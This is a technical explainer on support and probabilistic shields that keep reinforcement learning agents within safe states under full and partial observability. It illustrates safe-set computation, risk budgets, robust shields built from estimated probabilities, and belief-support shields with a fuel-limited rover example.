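# Support shielding for decision processes with observed and hidden safety-critical state

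## What a shield does and the models it relies on

A shield sits between a decision-making policy and its environment and blocks any action that could take the system out of a safe set of states. Researchers study shields mainly for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward and, without a shield, will try dangerous actions along with useful ones. A support shield is a strict kind of shield that considers which outcomes are possible but not how likely each one is. It therefore needs only a graph of which states can follow which, without probabilities. This makes it cautious, since it treats a one-in-a-million outcome the same as a likely one. Building such a shield is fairly straightforward when the agent can see the whole state of its environment. It is harder when the agent sees only part of the state, and hardest when the hidden part (the fuel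 left in a tank, for example) determines whether an action is safe.

### A rover with a fuel gauge

In a simple example, a rover moves along a track of four cells, numbered 0 to 3. Cell 0 has a fuel station, which fills the rover's 12-unit tank on every arrival. Each action moves the rover one cell left or right and burns either 1 or 2 units, depending on the ground. At cell 0 the rover can only move right, and at cell 3 it can only move left. It fails if it runs out of fuel anywhere except cell 0, so it may use its last unit to reach the station. Cell 3 has rock samples, which give the rover a reason to go there. A full tank is just enough for the trip, because going directly to cell 3 and back takes six moves and burns at most 12 units. The example is a one-dimensional variant of Refuel, one of the test environments that Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) used to study shields in *Safe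 Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*. In Refuel, a rover crosses a six-by-six grid, steers around an obstacle and recharges at stations on the way.

The standard model for such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set $S$ of states, a set $A$ of actions and, for each state $s$ and action $a$, a probability distribution $T(s,a,\cdot)$ over next states, where $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability of moving to $s'$. The agent sees the state. For the rover, a state is a pair of its cell and its remaining fuel, and the rover starts in (0, 12). If a move burns 2 units with probability $p$ and 1 unit otherwise, driving right from (0, 12) leads to (1, 10) with probability $p$ and to (1, 11) with probability $1-p$. The support of a distribution is the set of outcomes with nonzero probability. In this example it contains (1, 10) and (1, 11), whether $p$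 is 0.5 or 0.001.

A policy is a rule that maps the state, or the history so far, to an action or a distribution over actions. Suppose training has produced a policy that looks sensible but is slightly flawed: drive right while the tank is more than half full, and otherwise drive left.

A safe set shows where the half-tank policy goes wrong. It is a set of states from each of which some action is certain to keep the system in the set. For the rover, the states with at least 2 units of fuel per cell of distance from the station form such a set: 2 units in cell 1, 4 in cell 2, 6 in cell 3. A move left burns at most 2 units and brings the rover one cell closer to the station, so the condition still holds afterwards. Realistic models are too large for anyone to work out the set by hand, so an algorithm has to compute it. The half-tank policy risks leaving the safe set from only one state, cell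 2 with 7 units, which the rover can reach on its way back from cell 3. Because 7 units is more than half a tank, the policy sends the rover back to cell 3. If that move burns 2 units, the rover has 5 left, and it will run out just short of the station if the next three moves each need 2 units.

A shield is a map from what the agent knows to the set of actions it may take. When the rover can see its fuel gauge, its shield takes the cell and the fuel level and permits the moves whose every possible outcome lies in the safe set. In (2, 8) it permits both directions. In (2, 7) it permits only left, so the half-tank policy has to go home. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a simple local mechanism that guarantees global safety. The shield checks one step, and the definition of the safe set covers all later steps. The shield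 also does not depend on the policy, so the same table of permitted moves can be used with any policy.

### Hiding the gauge

Without its fuel gauge, the rover sees only which cell it is in. The model then becomes a partially observable MDP (POMDP), an MDP in which the agent receives observations that depend on the state but does not see the state itself. The probability $Z(o \mid s)$ that state $s$ produces observation $o$ is called the emission probability. For this rover, it is 1 if $o$ is the true cell number and 0 otherwise. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020) also gives each state one fixed observation, and notes that the general case reduces to this one. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) keeps probabilistic observations because it studies agents whose neural networks sometimes misread the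 sensors.

The current observation is no longer enough to determine which actions are safe. A rover that has driven straight from the station to cell 2 has burnt between 2 and 4 units and has 8 to 10 left, so it can safely go on to cell 3. A rover that went to cell 2, back to cell 1 and out to cell 2 again has 4 to 8 units left. If it goes on, it may arrive in cell 3 with 2 units where it needs 6. Both rovers observe "cell 2", but they have different histories, where a history is the sequence of actions and observations so far. A shield for a POMDP therefore maps histories to sets of permitted actions.

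Histories grow without end, so it helps to condense them. The belief $b$ is the probability distribution over states given the history. After an action $a$ and a new observation $o$, Bayes' rule turns it into a new belief $b'$:

$$b'(s') = \frac{Z(o \mid s') \sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\, b(s)}{\sum_{s''} Z(o \mid s'') \sum_{s} T(s,a,s'')\, b(s)}$$

The sum in the numerator applies the transition model to the old belief, giving the probability of being in $s'$ before accounting for the observation. The factor $Z(o \mid s')$ then weights each state by the probability of observing $o$ there, and the denominator rescales the results so they sum to one.

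If $p = 0.1$, the rover that drove straight to cell 2 has a belief of 0.81 on 10 units, 0.18 on 9 and 0.01 on 8. So far, the observations have only confirmed the cell. Now suppose the rover also had a warning lamp that lights with probability 0.9 at 8 units or fewer and with probability 0.1 above that. If the lamp comes on, the three products in the numerator are 0.081, 0.018 and 0.009, which add up to 0.108. The new belief is 0.75, 0.17 and 0.08, so the worst case is about eight times as likely as before.

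The belief support is the set of states that are possible given the history, whatever their probabilities. For this rover it is (2, 8), (2, 9) and (2, 10). The lamp does not change it, because the lamp can light in error and so rules out no state. An observation removes a state from the support only if that state could not have produced it. Moves tend to widen the support, and a visit to the station reduces it to the single state (0, 12). To track the support, the agent needs the graph of the POMDP but not its probabilities. A support shield for a POMDP decides from the belief support alone, so the lit lamp would not change its decision.

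### Staying safe and getting somewhere

So far the rover has only had to avoid running dry. This is an avoid specification, which requires that the system never enter a bad state. A rover can satisfy it by shuttling between cells 0 and 1 forever, without ever collecting a rock. A reach-avoid specification also requires the system to reach a goal state with probability one.

"With probability one" is slightly weaker than "on every possible run", as Junges and colleagues point out. If the rover chooses uniformly at random among the moves that the shield permits, then each time it leaves the station it has at least one chance in four of driving straight on to cell 3, so it will eventually get there with probability one. An endless run that never reaches cell 3 is possible, but its probability is zero. Avoiding bad states with probability one, however, does mean avoiding them on every possible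 run, because any path to a bad state has finitely many steps, each with positive probability, and so has positive probability itself. Both specifications therefore depend only on the graph, so support is enough to decide them.

A reach-avoid shield keeps the agent out of places from which it can no longer be certain of reaching the goal, but the policy has to get the agent there. Junges and colleagues prove that the policy reaches the goal with probability one if it is fair, which means roughly that it never permanently gives up on any permitted action. Policies that explore at random satisfy this condition. The theorem does not limit how long this takes, which can matter a good deal in practice. In one environment that Carr and colleagues tested, an agent has to slip past a faster robot to reach an exit, and a shielded agent acting at random succeeded in only about 8% of episodes.

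### Penalties and cost limits

Blocking actions is one way to make a learner safer. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) discusses it alongside two others: shaping the reward to penalize dangerous actions, and adding a separate cost function that the learner has to keep within a limit.

The rover in cell 2 with 7 units shows the difference. With $p = 0.1$, turning round for a second visit to cell 3 strands it only if that move and the three moves home all use 2 units, which has a probability of one in ten thousand. Say the visit earns 10 points and stranding carries a penalty of 1,000. The expected penalty is then 0.1 points against a gain of 10, so a learner that maximises expected reward will turn round. A larger penalty raises the reward needed to justify the risk, but a large enough reward will still justify it. A limit on the expected number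 of strandings, say one per thousand trips, also allows the move. The shield blocks it for any $p$ above zero.

Under the half-tank policy, the rover reaches the state where it risks stranding itself on about 29% of its trips, but it is stranded only about once in 34,000 trips. The penalty doesn't appear in the learner's data until the first stranding. Carr and colleagues observe that an agent without a shield has to take an action before it can learn that the action may end badly.

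Experiments support this, with some reservations. Könighofer and colleagues trained an agent to deliver packages by drone while a second drone tried to ram it. They subtracted reward for every safety violation. The agent eventually learned to avoid collisions without a shield, but with one it never collided and learned the task in a fraction of the time. In the tests of Carr and colleagues, an unshielded learner committed on average 3,153 violations in 5,000 training episodes, with at most one per episode, and still committed 1,023 after training. The shielded learner committed none. This was a less clean test of penalties than the drone experiment, because two of the six environments attached no negative reward to the bad outcome.

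The shield achieves this record by giving up rock samples to avoid a risk of one in ten thousand. Heck and colleagues warn that a classical shield may block most actions when nearly all of them carry some small risk. A shield also requires a model that identifies the danger before the first move, whereas a penalty requires only a signal after something has gone wrong.

### The model has to be right where it matters

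Every guarantee in this field holds only if that model is accurate. If the ground near cell 3 turns out to be soft sand, where a move can use 3 units, the rover in cell 3 with 6 units can run out in cell 1 after two permitted moves, even though it started inside the safe set the shield computed. Könighofer and colleagues similarly note that a shield can ensure that a system never reaches a state labeled "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system correctly classifies the object ahead.

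Much of the model can be wrong or missing without making the shield unsafe. The shield does not depend on rewards or on features with no bearing on safety, such as the quality of the rocks. A support shield does not depend on the exact probabilities either, as long as the right ones are above zero. Carr and colleagues state that, for an avoid specification, the model may contain transitions that never occur in reality but must not omit any that do. (A sentence introducing their theorem reverses this condition, but the formal definition is correct.) If the model wrongly allowed for burns of 3 units everywhere, the rover would never be stranded, but the shield would keep it out of cell 3 altogether, because no route there would leave the 9 units needed under that model for the way back.

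Reach-avoid specifications require more of the model, which needs the exact graph, with every transition that can happen and no others. A transition that cannot happen may add a false path to the goal, and the shield would then let the agent enter states from which the goal is unreachable. Both results also assume that the observations are modelled correctly. Suppose the model treats a dark warning lamp as proof that the tank holds more than 8 units. If the bulb has failed and the tank holds 8 units or fewer, the update deletes the true state from the belief support, and the shield then decides which actions to allow based only on states the rover is not in.

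### Where the idea comes from

Könighofer and colleagues place shields within the older theory of supervisory control, in which a high-level controller may disable some actions of the controllers below it. The work that led to support shields began with hardware. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) attached shields to reactive systems, circuits that must respond to each input at once, when the design was too complex to verify. In its example, the shield for a traffic-light controller at the crossing of a highway and a farm road corrects the output if both roads would get a green light, or if either would while an emergency vehicle approaches, and otherwise interferes as little as it can. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied shields to learning agents. It placed the shield either before the learner, to provide a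 list of safe actions, or after it, to correct unsafe choices. Junges and colleagues then studied agents that do not see the state, and computed winning regions, which are sets of belief supports from which some policy is certain to meet the specification. Carr and colleagues combined the resulting shields with five deep reinforcement learning algorithms. Their version of Refuel gave the rover noisy information about its position and battery. When Scarbro and Mangal adapted it in 2026, they found that a trained controller could solve the original almost perfectly, which left little for a shield to improve, so they withheld from the agent whether it had crashed and whether it had any fuel left. This made fuel a latent safety-critical variable, a part of the state that decides whether an action is safe but is not given by the current observation, as it is for the rover without a gauge.

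## Building a shield when the state is observed

When the rover can read its fuel gauge, a short calculation shows that its safe set consists of the states with at least 2 units of fuel per cell of distance from the station. An algorithm can find the same set without reasoning specific to fuel or distance. It first removes the failure states, then repeatedly removes every state in which each available action may lead to a removed state, until there are no more to remove. The remaining states form the safe set, and the shield permits exactly those actions whose possible successors are all in it.

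If $B$ is the set of failure states, the procedure computes

$$W_0 = S \setminus B, \qquad W_{i+1} = \{\, s \in W_i : \text{some action } a \text{ has } \operatorname{supp} T(s,a,\cdot) \subseteq W_i \,\}.$$

The sets can only shrink and the model is finite, so the process stops at a fixed point, a set $W$ that another round would leave unchanged. In a state $s$ of $W$, the shield permits the actions $a$ with $\operatorname{supp} T(s,a,\cdot) \subseteq W$. There is always at least one such action, because the process would have removed any state without one. The shield therefore never blocks all the actions of an agent that starts in $W$.

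### The rover's forty safe states

The rover's model has 52 states, one for each combination of 4 cells and 13 fuel levels (0 to 12). The station in cell 0 fills the tank, so the rover always leaves that cell with 12 units. A move that needs more fuel than the tank holds counts as running dry. The initial bad states are the three with an empty tank in cell 1, 2 or 3. The table lists the fuel levels that each round removes.

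| Round | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | States removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 5 |
| 2 | none | 3 | 3, 4 | 3 |
| 3 | none | none | 5 | 1 |

The state with the rover in cell 2 and 2 units of fuel is removed in round 1, because either move may burn both units and leave the rover with an empty tank in cell 1 or cell 3. Cell 3 with 5 units is removed in round 3, because the rover may burn 2 units on the way to cell 2, 2 more on the way to cell 1, and then need 2 when it has only 1 left. Each round covers one more move ahead. A fourth round removes nothing, and the 40 remaining states are those where the fuel is at least twice the distance to the station.

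In cell 1, the shield permits "right" only with 6 or more units, since the move may burn 2 and cell 2 requires 4. In cell 2, it permits "right" only with 8 or more. It permits "left" in every state of the safe set outside the station.

Könighofer and colleagues describe a backward traversal from the failure states, which takes time proportional to the size of the graph. This avoids scanning all the states in every round, which would be wasteful in a large model. The researchers report that current methods can handle environments with billions of states, but that real applications may need far more. The method also covers rules about time or past events, if the state records the information needed to check them. For instance, to require the rover to be back at the station within eight moves, one adds a move counter to the state and marks as a failure any state in which the counter has run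 out and the rover is not at the station.

### Why the probabilities drop out

The procedure uses only the support of the transition function $T$, so the same 40 states remain for any chance above zero that a move burns 2 units. Könighofer and colleagues describe the computation as a game in which an opponent picks the outcome of every action from the outcomes with nonzero probability, regardless of how likely each one is. The procedure keeps the states from which the agent can avoid failure whatever the opponent picks.

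However, it matters whether that chance is zero. If moves never burned 2 units, 3 units would be enough to get home from cell 3, but any chance of burning 2, however small, raises the requirement to 6.

For an avoid specification, this shield is also the most permissive one possible. It blocks an action in a safe state only if the action may lead to a removed state. From a removed state, every action has some chance of leading to a state removed in an earlier round, and so on back to a failure state. After a blocked action, the agent therefore fails with positive probability whatever it does. A policy that satisfies the avoid specification never takes a blocked action, so it runs the same with or without the shield. Heck and colleagues credit this result to Alshiekh and colleagues' work on shielded learning and split it into two guarantees. The shield is safe, because it turns every policy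 into a safe one, and maximally permissive, because it leaves every safe policy unchanged.

No shield of this kind can be both for a reach-avoid specification. The rover can turn back at cell 1 any finite number of times and still reach cell 3 later. It must not turn back forever, but there is no particular turn at which the shield should block it. A reach-avoid shield therefore also removes the states from which no permitted route leads to the goal, and relies on a fair policy to reach the goal from the remaining states. In the rover example, this removes none of the 40 states, because from each one the rover can drive home, refuel and go on to cell 3.

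### Offering a list or correcting a choice

There are two ways to attach a shield to a learner. A pre-shield gives the learner a list of permitted actions before it chooses. A post-shield lets the learner choose first and replaces any action that is not permitted. In cell 2 with 7 units, where the half-tank policy would drive right, a pre-shield offers only "left", while a post-shield replaces "right" with "left".

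With two directions the replacement is obvious, but on a grid a post-shield has to choose among several safe actions. Alshiekh and colleagues' shield uses an arbitrary one, fixed in advance. They also describe a variant in which the agent submits a ranked list of actions and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one. The shield chooses an action that isn't on the list only if every listed action is unsafe.

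Könighofer and colleagues compare how the two arrangements work with learning algorithms. Pre-shielding leaves the final decision with the learning algorithm. It is easy to add when the algorithm has a version that accepts a list of forbidden actions, as proximal policy optimization and deep Q-learning do, but can be difficult otherwise. Post-shielding works with almost any algorithm because it overwrites the output, but a careless implementation can mislead the learner. If the rover chooses "right", the shield executes "left", and the learner credits the reward for going home to "right", it will come to value an action that it never took. Crediting the reward to the action that the shield executed avoids this problem.

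A learning algorithm that converges in an ordinary MDP also converges behind a fixed pre-shield or post-shield, because the shield and the environment together form another MDP. Neither kind of shield is safer, and Heck and colleagues show how to convert between them. The pre-shield allows the actions that the post-shield would leave unchanged, and the post-shield needs only a rule for replacing the others. Their rule removes the unsafe actions from the policy's distribution and rescales the remaining probabilities. If a policy on a grid goes left with probability 0.5, right with 0.3 and up with 0.2, and only "right" is unsafe, the shielded policy goes left with probability 0.71 and up with 0.29.

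### When no action is free of risk

If every move has a 1% chance of breaking an axle, and a broken axle counts as a failure, the first round of elimination removes every remaining state, so no shield can be built. Könighofer and colleagues give sensors and actuators as a realistic case. These parts do fail, though rarely, so a model that ignores their failures is too optimistic, but a shield that must rule out every failure cannot permit any action.

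An obvious repair is to limit the risk of each step and permit any action with at most a 1% chance of immediate failure. This does not bound the total. A policy that uses its whole allowance at every step fails within 100 steps with probability

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63.$$

A better shield looks ahead. Let $r(s)$ be the lowest probability of ever reaching a failure state from $s$, which the agent achieves by acting as safely as it can from then on. The risk of an action is the average of this quantity over its outcomes,

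$$r(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\, r(s'),$$

and the shield permits $a$ if $r(s,a)$ is at most some limit $\varepsilon$. Dynamic programming computes these values in much the same way as it computes expected rewards.

Even this does not bound the total risk, as Könighofer and colleagues show with a thought experiment. An agent takes four steps, and at each one it can choose action A, which is harmless, or action B, which fails with probability 0.1. The limit on the overall probability of failure is also 0.1. At every step the shield calculates the risk of taking B now and A from then on, which is 0.1, so it permits B. Because this calculation leaves out the risks the agent has already taken and any it takes later, the agent can take B all four times and fail with probability 0.34.

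A shield could forbid B altogether, but in other models a rule this strict blocks every action, even when safe policies exist. It could instead permit B only if the agent has not already taken it. This respects the limit, but such rules are hard to compute and tend to be conservative, because they restrict the agent for past risks even when nothing went wrong. Könighofer and colleagues choose the look-ahead shield despite its weaker guarantee because, like the strict shield, it permits any action after which the agent can still meet the specification.

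The rover has the same problem. Suppose a move burns 2 units with probability 0.1. If the rover turns round in cell 2 with 7 units left to visit cell 3 again, it has a 0.0001 risk of stranding itself. A shield with $\varepsilon = 0.001$ permits this on every trip, and a rover that keeps doing it will eventually strand itself with probability one.

Long missions make the infinite look-ahead unhelpful as well. With a 1% chance of a broken axle on every move, $r(s)$ is 1 everywhere, since an axle will break sooner or later. Designers therefore often count only failures within the next $h$ steps, where $h$ might be the length of the mission. If $h$ is too short, the shield misses later failures that result from the agent's current choices. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) includes a test environment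 called crossroads, in which the agent picks one of two roads and then follows it for 100 steps. One road is safe, while the other offers more reward but carries a risk of slipping into an unsafe state. The trained agents ended 40.1% of their episodes unsafely with a look-ahead of 75 steps or fewer, and none with 100 steps or more. However, a longer look-ahead can also reduce the reward. In another of the paper's environments, where the agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well, raising the look-ahead from 6 steps to 200 cut the share of unsafe episodes from 47.1% to 1.5% but lowered the average reward from 24.61 to 1.24.

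### Comparing an action with the safest one

A fixed limit can leave the agent stuck in a state where even the safest action exceeds it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018), the preprint of a paper that Jansen and colleagues published in 2020, avoids this by judging each action against the safest one available. For a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1, the resulting $\delta$-shield permits $a$ in $s$ if

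$$\delta \cdot r(s,a) \le r(s).$$

With $\delta = 1$ the shield permits only the safest actions, and with $\delta = 0$ it permits every action. With $\delta = 0.5$ it permits actions with up to twice the risk of the safest one. If the safest action has a risk of 2%, for example, an action with a risk of 3% is permitted and one with 5% is blocked. The shield stores the risks in a lookup table, so an operator can change $\delta$ while the system runs.

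The safest action always passes, so the agent has at least one allowed action in every state. But if the safest action has no risk, as in all 40 of the rover's safe states, any $\delta$ above zero gives the strict shield again, which still forbids the rover's one-in-ten-thousand risk. If the safest action has a risk of 40%, a $\delta$ of 0.5 allows an action with a risk of 80%.

The shield also does not bound the total probability of failure. Heck and colleagues give an example with three stages and an overall limit of 0.2. In each of the first two stages, the agent can choose between a harmless action and one that fails with probability 0.1. The third stage carries an unavoidable risk of 0.1. Taking one risky action gives a total of 0.19, which is within the limit. A shield with $\delta = 0.5$ permits the risky action at the first stage because 0.19 is less than twice the minimum of 0.1,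 and it permits the action again at the second stage by the same comparison. An agent that takes both fails with probability 0.271. The second risky action is acceptable only if the agent did not take the first, and a $\delta$-shield does not record whether it did.

### No shield for a risk limit is both safe and maximally permissive

Heck and colleagues prove that, for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state model in which no shield is both safe and maximally permissive, however much of the past it records.

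For a limit of 0.5, their model amounts to a fair coin that sends the agent into a left or a right room, each with a harmless action and a fatal one. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one room fails with probability 0.5, which is within the limit, while a policy that takes it in both always fails. Suppose the agent chooses the fatal action in the left room. Blocking it interferes with a policy that may be safe overall, since it may take the harmless action in the right room. If the shield permits it, however, it must block the fatal action in the right room, which interferes with the policy that takes it only there. To avoid interfering with safe policies, the shield would need information about what the policy does in the other room, but it observes only one path at a time.

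The impossibility leaves a choice of which guarantee to weaken. The optimistic shield in the paper assumes that the policy acts as safely as possible wherever the shield has not seen it act. It adds up the extra risk along the path so far,

$$\sum_{k} \Pr(h_k)\,\bigl(r(s_k,d_k) - r(s_k)\bigr),$$

where $h_k$ is the history up to step $k$, $s_k$ is the state at that point, $d_k$ is the distribution over actions that the policy chose there and $r(s_k,d_k)$ is the average risk of those actions. It permits the policy's choices while this sum is at most the limit minus $r(s_0)$, the unavoidable risk at the start, and after that permits only the safest actions. This leaves every safe policy alone, but it may also let an unsafe one through. In the two rooms, a fatal choice adds $0.5 \times (1 - 0) = 0.5$, exactly the allowance, so the shield permits it on the left and equally on the right.

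The pessimistic shield assumes the worst case for unseen paths and permits a risky action only once the policy's earlier choices have been safe enough to offset the risk. It is safe, but in the two rooms it blocks both fatal actions. In experiments by Heck and colleagues, it permitted the same actions as the strict shield, while the optimistic shield blocked only a few clearly dangerous ones.

Saturated shields, as the paper calls them, lie between the two. They are safe, but permitting any further policy would make them unsafe. For the two rooms, one saturated shield permits the fatal action only on the left, another only on the right, and others permit it with limited probability in each. Such shields always exist, but there is no known general algorithm for computing one directly. Heck and colleagues work towards one step by step, going through logged behaviour and permitting each choice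 if the shield remains safe. The order matters because permitting a useless choice early can use up allowed risk that a more useful choice would need later.

The same procedure can run while the agent operates, but the shield may change only between episodes. If it changed after every step, an agent that the coin sent to the left room would be allowed to take the fatal action there, and an agent sent to the right room would be allowed to take it there. The policy would then always fail, even though each of these shields would be safe on its own.

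### Adding a risk budget to the state

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, bound the total risk by making the remaining allowance part of the state. The agent is in a pair $(s,q)$, where $q$ is the greatest probability of failure that it may still incur from here on. It starts with $q$ equal to the overall limit. With each action $a$, the agent also chooses a budget $q(s')$ for every possible next state, subject to two conditions:

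$$\sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\, q(s') \le q \qquad \text{and} \qquad q(s') \ge r(s') \text{ for every } s'.$$

The budgets assigned to the next states must average no more than the current budget, and each must be at least as large as the unavoidable risk in that state. If no assignment of budgets meets both conditions, the shield blocks the action. The agent may also randomise over actions, in which case the average includes them too.

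Suppose the rover's operators accept a probability of 0.001 that it strands itself during its mission. The rover is in cell 2 with 7 units and its full risk budget. A move right leads with probability 0.1 to cell 3 with 5 units, where the unavoidable risk is 0.001 because the rover is stranded if all three moves home use 2 units. With probability 0.9 it leads to cell 3 with 6 units, where the unavoidable risk is zero. Giving the bad outcome its minimum of 0.001 uses $0.1 \times 0.001 = 0.0001$ of the budget. The remaining 0.0009, divided by 0.9, leaves a budget of 0.001 for the good outcome. The split is valid, so the shield permits the move that the strict shield blocks.

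If the good outcome occurs, the rover keeps its full budget and can try the same thing on a later trip. If the bad outcome occurs, it must use its whole budget to get home. If its next move then burns only 1 unit, it arrives in cell 2 with 4 units and a budget of zero, and must follow the strict shield from then on. The rover can therefore keep making second visits until the bad outcome occurs once. The total risk stays within 0.001 however long the mission lasts, whereas a look-ahead limit of the same size let it grow to one.

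Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that chooses actions based on the current state and budget keeps the total within the limit. If the values $r(s)$ are exact, the best such policy earns as much reward as the best safe policy of any kind. In practice an algorithm approximates $r(s)$, and any error must be an overestimate. Ordinary value iteration approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early would understate the risk. The paper therefore uses a variant that also computes an upper bound.

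This construction also handles the two rooms. With a budget of 0.5 before the coin falls, the agent may assign 1 to the left room and 0 to the right, or the reverse, or 0.5 to each. The impossibility proof still holds, but it applies to shields that see only the path and the current choice. Here the policy must also declare in advance how much risk it will take in each room, including one it may never enter. As a result, this shield can't wrap an existing policy that outputs only actions. The learner also faces a larger problem, because each state includes a continuous budget and the learner must choose how to split it at every step. In the paper's tests, it learned more slowly than an unshielded learner.

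### Shields from estimated probabilities

All these quantitative shields need the transition probabilities, and small errors can matter. If the rover's model puts the chance of a costly move at 0.1 but the true chance is 0.2, turning round in cell 2 with 7 units has a risk of 0.0016 instead of 0.0001, which exceeds the whole risk budget. Three papers from 2026 build shields from data instead of assuming known probabilities. Each can start from a known transition graph, which is enough for the strict shield, and use the data to also allow actions with a small risk.

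Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, work with a fixed log of past behaviour and no chance to collect more. From the log they build an interval MDP, a model that gives a range for each transition probability instead of a single number. If the log contains $N$ samples of an action in a state, the range extends on either side of the estimate by

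$$\eta = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_T)}{2N}},$$

where $\delta_T$ is the chance that this particular range misses the true value. The shield then assumes the worst probabilities within the ranges.

Suppose the rover's log has 100 samples of each relevant move, a tenth of them costly, and $\delta_T$ is 0.001. Then $\eta$ is 0.195, and the chance of a costly move could be as high as 0.295. The second visit strands the rover if four moves in a row are costly, so its worst-case risk is $0.295^4 \approx 0.0076$, and a shield with a limit of 0.001 blocks it. With 10,000 samples of each move, $\eta$ falls to 0.0195 and the worst-case risk to about 0.0002, so the shield permits the visit.

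Galesloot and colleagues guarantee, with a chosen level of confidence, that the true model lies within all the ranges at once, so a permitted action leaves a way to stay within the limit from that point on. They assume the designer knows the graph, the unsafe states and the target states. They also disregard past risk to keep the computation manageable, so their shield limits the risk ahead at each step but does not bound the total over many steps.

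A limit on the total again requires the budget. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) replace the average in the budget condition with the worst average that the ranges allow. They prove that, with the stated confidence, every policy that obeys the shield keeps its total risk within the limit, and that the loss of reward shrinks as the ranges narrow. Their method requires samples of every action in every state, which it collects with a simulator. The experiments took between 10 and 20,000 samples per state-action pair. In one environment the smaller samples left the ranges so wide that no shield could meet the limit.

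This method also works without a known graph if the designer knows a minimum probability $p_{\min}$ for every transition that exists. If the lower ends of the ranges for the outcomes already seen add up to more than $1 - p_{\min}$, the remaining probability is less than $p_{\min}$, which is too small for another outcome to exist. Samples alone could not rule one out. The paper also tests budget shields that treat the estimated probabilities as exact, and these often missed the required level of safety with small and medium samples. The tests used 15 evaluation episodes in each of three runs, which is enough to expose large violations but far too few to confirm a limit of 1%, so the reason to trust the robust shield is the proof rather than the tests.

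Brorholt and colleagues collect data while the agent learns, instead of using a simulator that can sample any state at will. They recompute the shield at intervals, by default every 1,000 episodes, so it starts out cautious and loosens as the estimates improve. They assume a known graph and compare several ways of estimating the probabilities. Only one, which uses the same kind of range as the offline method, has a guarantee for a finite amount of data, and it is not their default. Like the offline shield, theirs ignores accumulated risk. When no action meets the limit, it permits the actions whose risk is close to that of the safest one.

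The difficulty specific to this setting is that a cautious shield can prevent the agent from collecting the data that would show an action to be harmless. If the estimates put an action's risk between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a shield that assumes the worst case will block the action, and the range will never narrow. Brorholt and colleagues found that worst-case shields did not always produce safer policies. In an aircraft-avoidance task, the shield held the agent to a mediocre but well-explored route when a safer one may have been available. They also tried shields that assume the best case within the ranges. Their main remedy is to let the agent's random exploration bypass the shield, which in their tests left about 5% of the agent's training steps unchecked.

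## Building a shield from the set of possible states

When the rover can read its fuel gauge, its shield looks up the current state in a table. Without the gauge, the rover can't tell which state to look up, but it can keep a list of the states it might be in. This list is the belief support, and a support shield has one table entry for each such list. The entry contains the actions that are safe in every listed state and that leave the rover able to stay safe afterwards, given the information it will have by then. Checking the second condition requires looking ahead, because an action can be safe in every listed state and still lead to a situation where no action is safe.

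### Updating the list after each move

The update takes two steps. For every state in the current support $B$, the agent collects every state that the action $a$ could lead to. It then discards those that could not have produced the observation $o$ it received:

$$B' = \{\, s' : Z(o \mid s') > 0 \text{ and } T(s,a,s') > 0 \text{ for some } s \in B \,\}.$$

If the rover is in cell 2 with 8, 9 or 10 units and drives right, it arrives in cell 3 with 6 or 7 units from 8, 7 or 8 from 9, and 8 or 9 from 10. The first step therefore gives four possible states in cell 3, with 6, 7, 8 and 9 units. The observation "cell 3" fits all four, so the second step discards none. If the tank also had an error-free float switch that read "high" at 8 units or more and "low" below that, a "high" reading would leave only the states with 8 and 9 units. A switch that could err in both directions would rule out no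 states, like the warning lamp.

The result is exactly the support of the belief that Bayes' rule would give, so the agent loses no information about which states are possible. Bayes' rule gives $s'$ a positive probability when $Z(o \mid s')$ and at least one term of the sum $\sum_s T(s,a,s')\,b(s)$ are positive, which is the condition in the formula.

### Why the support is enough

A belief is winning if some policy is certain to meet the specification from it. For avoid and reach-avoid specifications, whether a belief is winning depends only on which states are possible, not on how likely each one is.

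Take a belief $b$ and a policy $\sigma$ that chooses its actions from the history since that point. The probability that the system ever fails is an average over the states it may be starting in:

$$\Pr\nolimits^{\sigma}_{b}(\text{fail}) = \sum_{s} b(s)\, \Pr\nolimits^{\sigma}_{s}(\text{fail}).$$

The policy cannot observe the state, so the same $\sigma$ appears in every term. Because no term is negative, the sum is zero exactly when the probability of failure is zero from every state in the support (every state with $b(s) > 0$). The same formula holds for the probability of reaching the goal. A weighted average of numbers that are at most 1 equals 1 only if every number with positive weight equals 1, so the policy reaches the goal with probability one from $b$ exactly when it does so from every state in the support.

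Neither condition depends on the size of $b(s)$, so a policy that wins from one belief wins from every belief with the same support, as Junges and colleagues state in a lemma. The support itself can therefore be called winning. The lemma also covers policies that choose actions based on the belief. If such a policy wins from $b$ and the true starting belief is some $b'$ with the same support, the agent can compute beliefs as though it had started from $b$, because those computations use only the history.

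If the rover is in cell 2 and could have 8, 9 or 10 units, adding a one-in-a-million chance that it has 7 makes the support shield block the move to cell 3, even though the total risk of stranding is then only one in ten billion.

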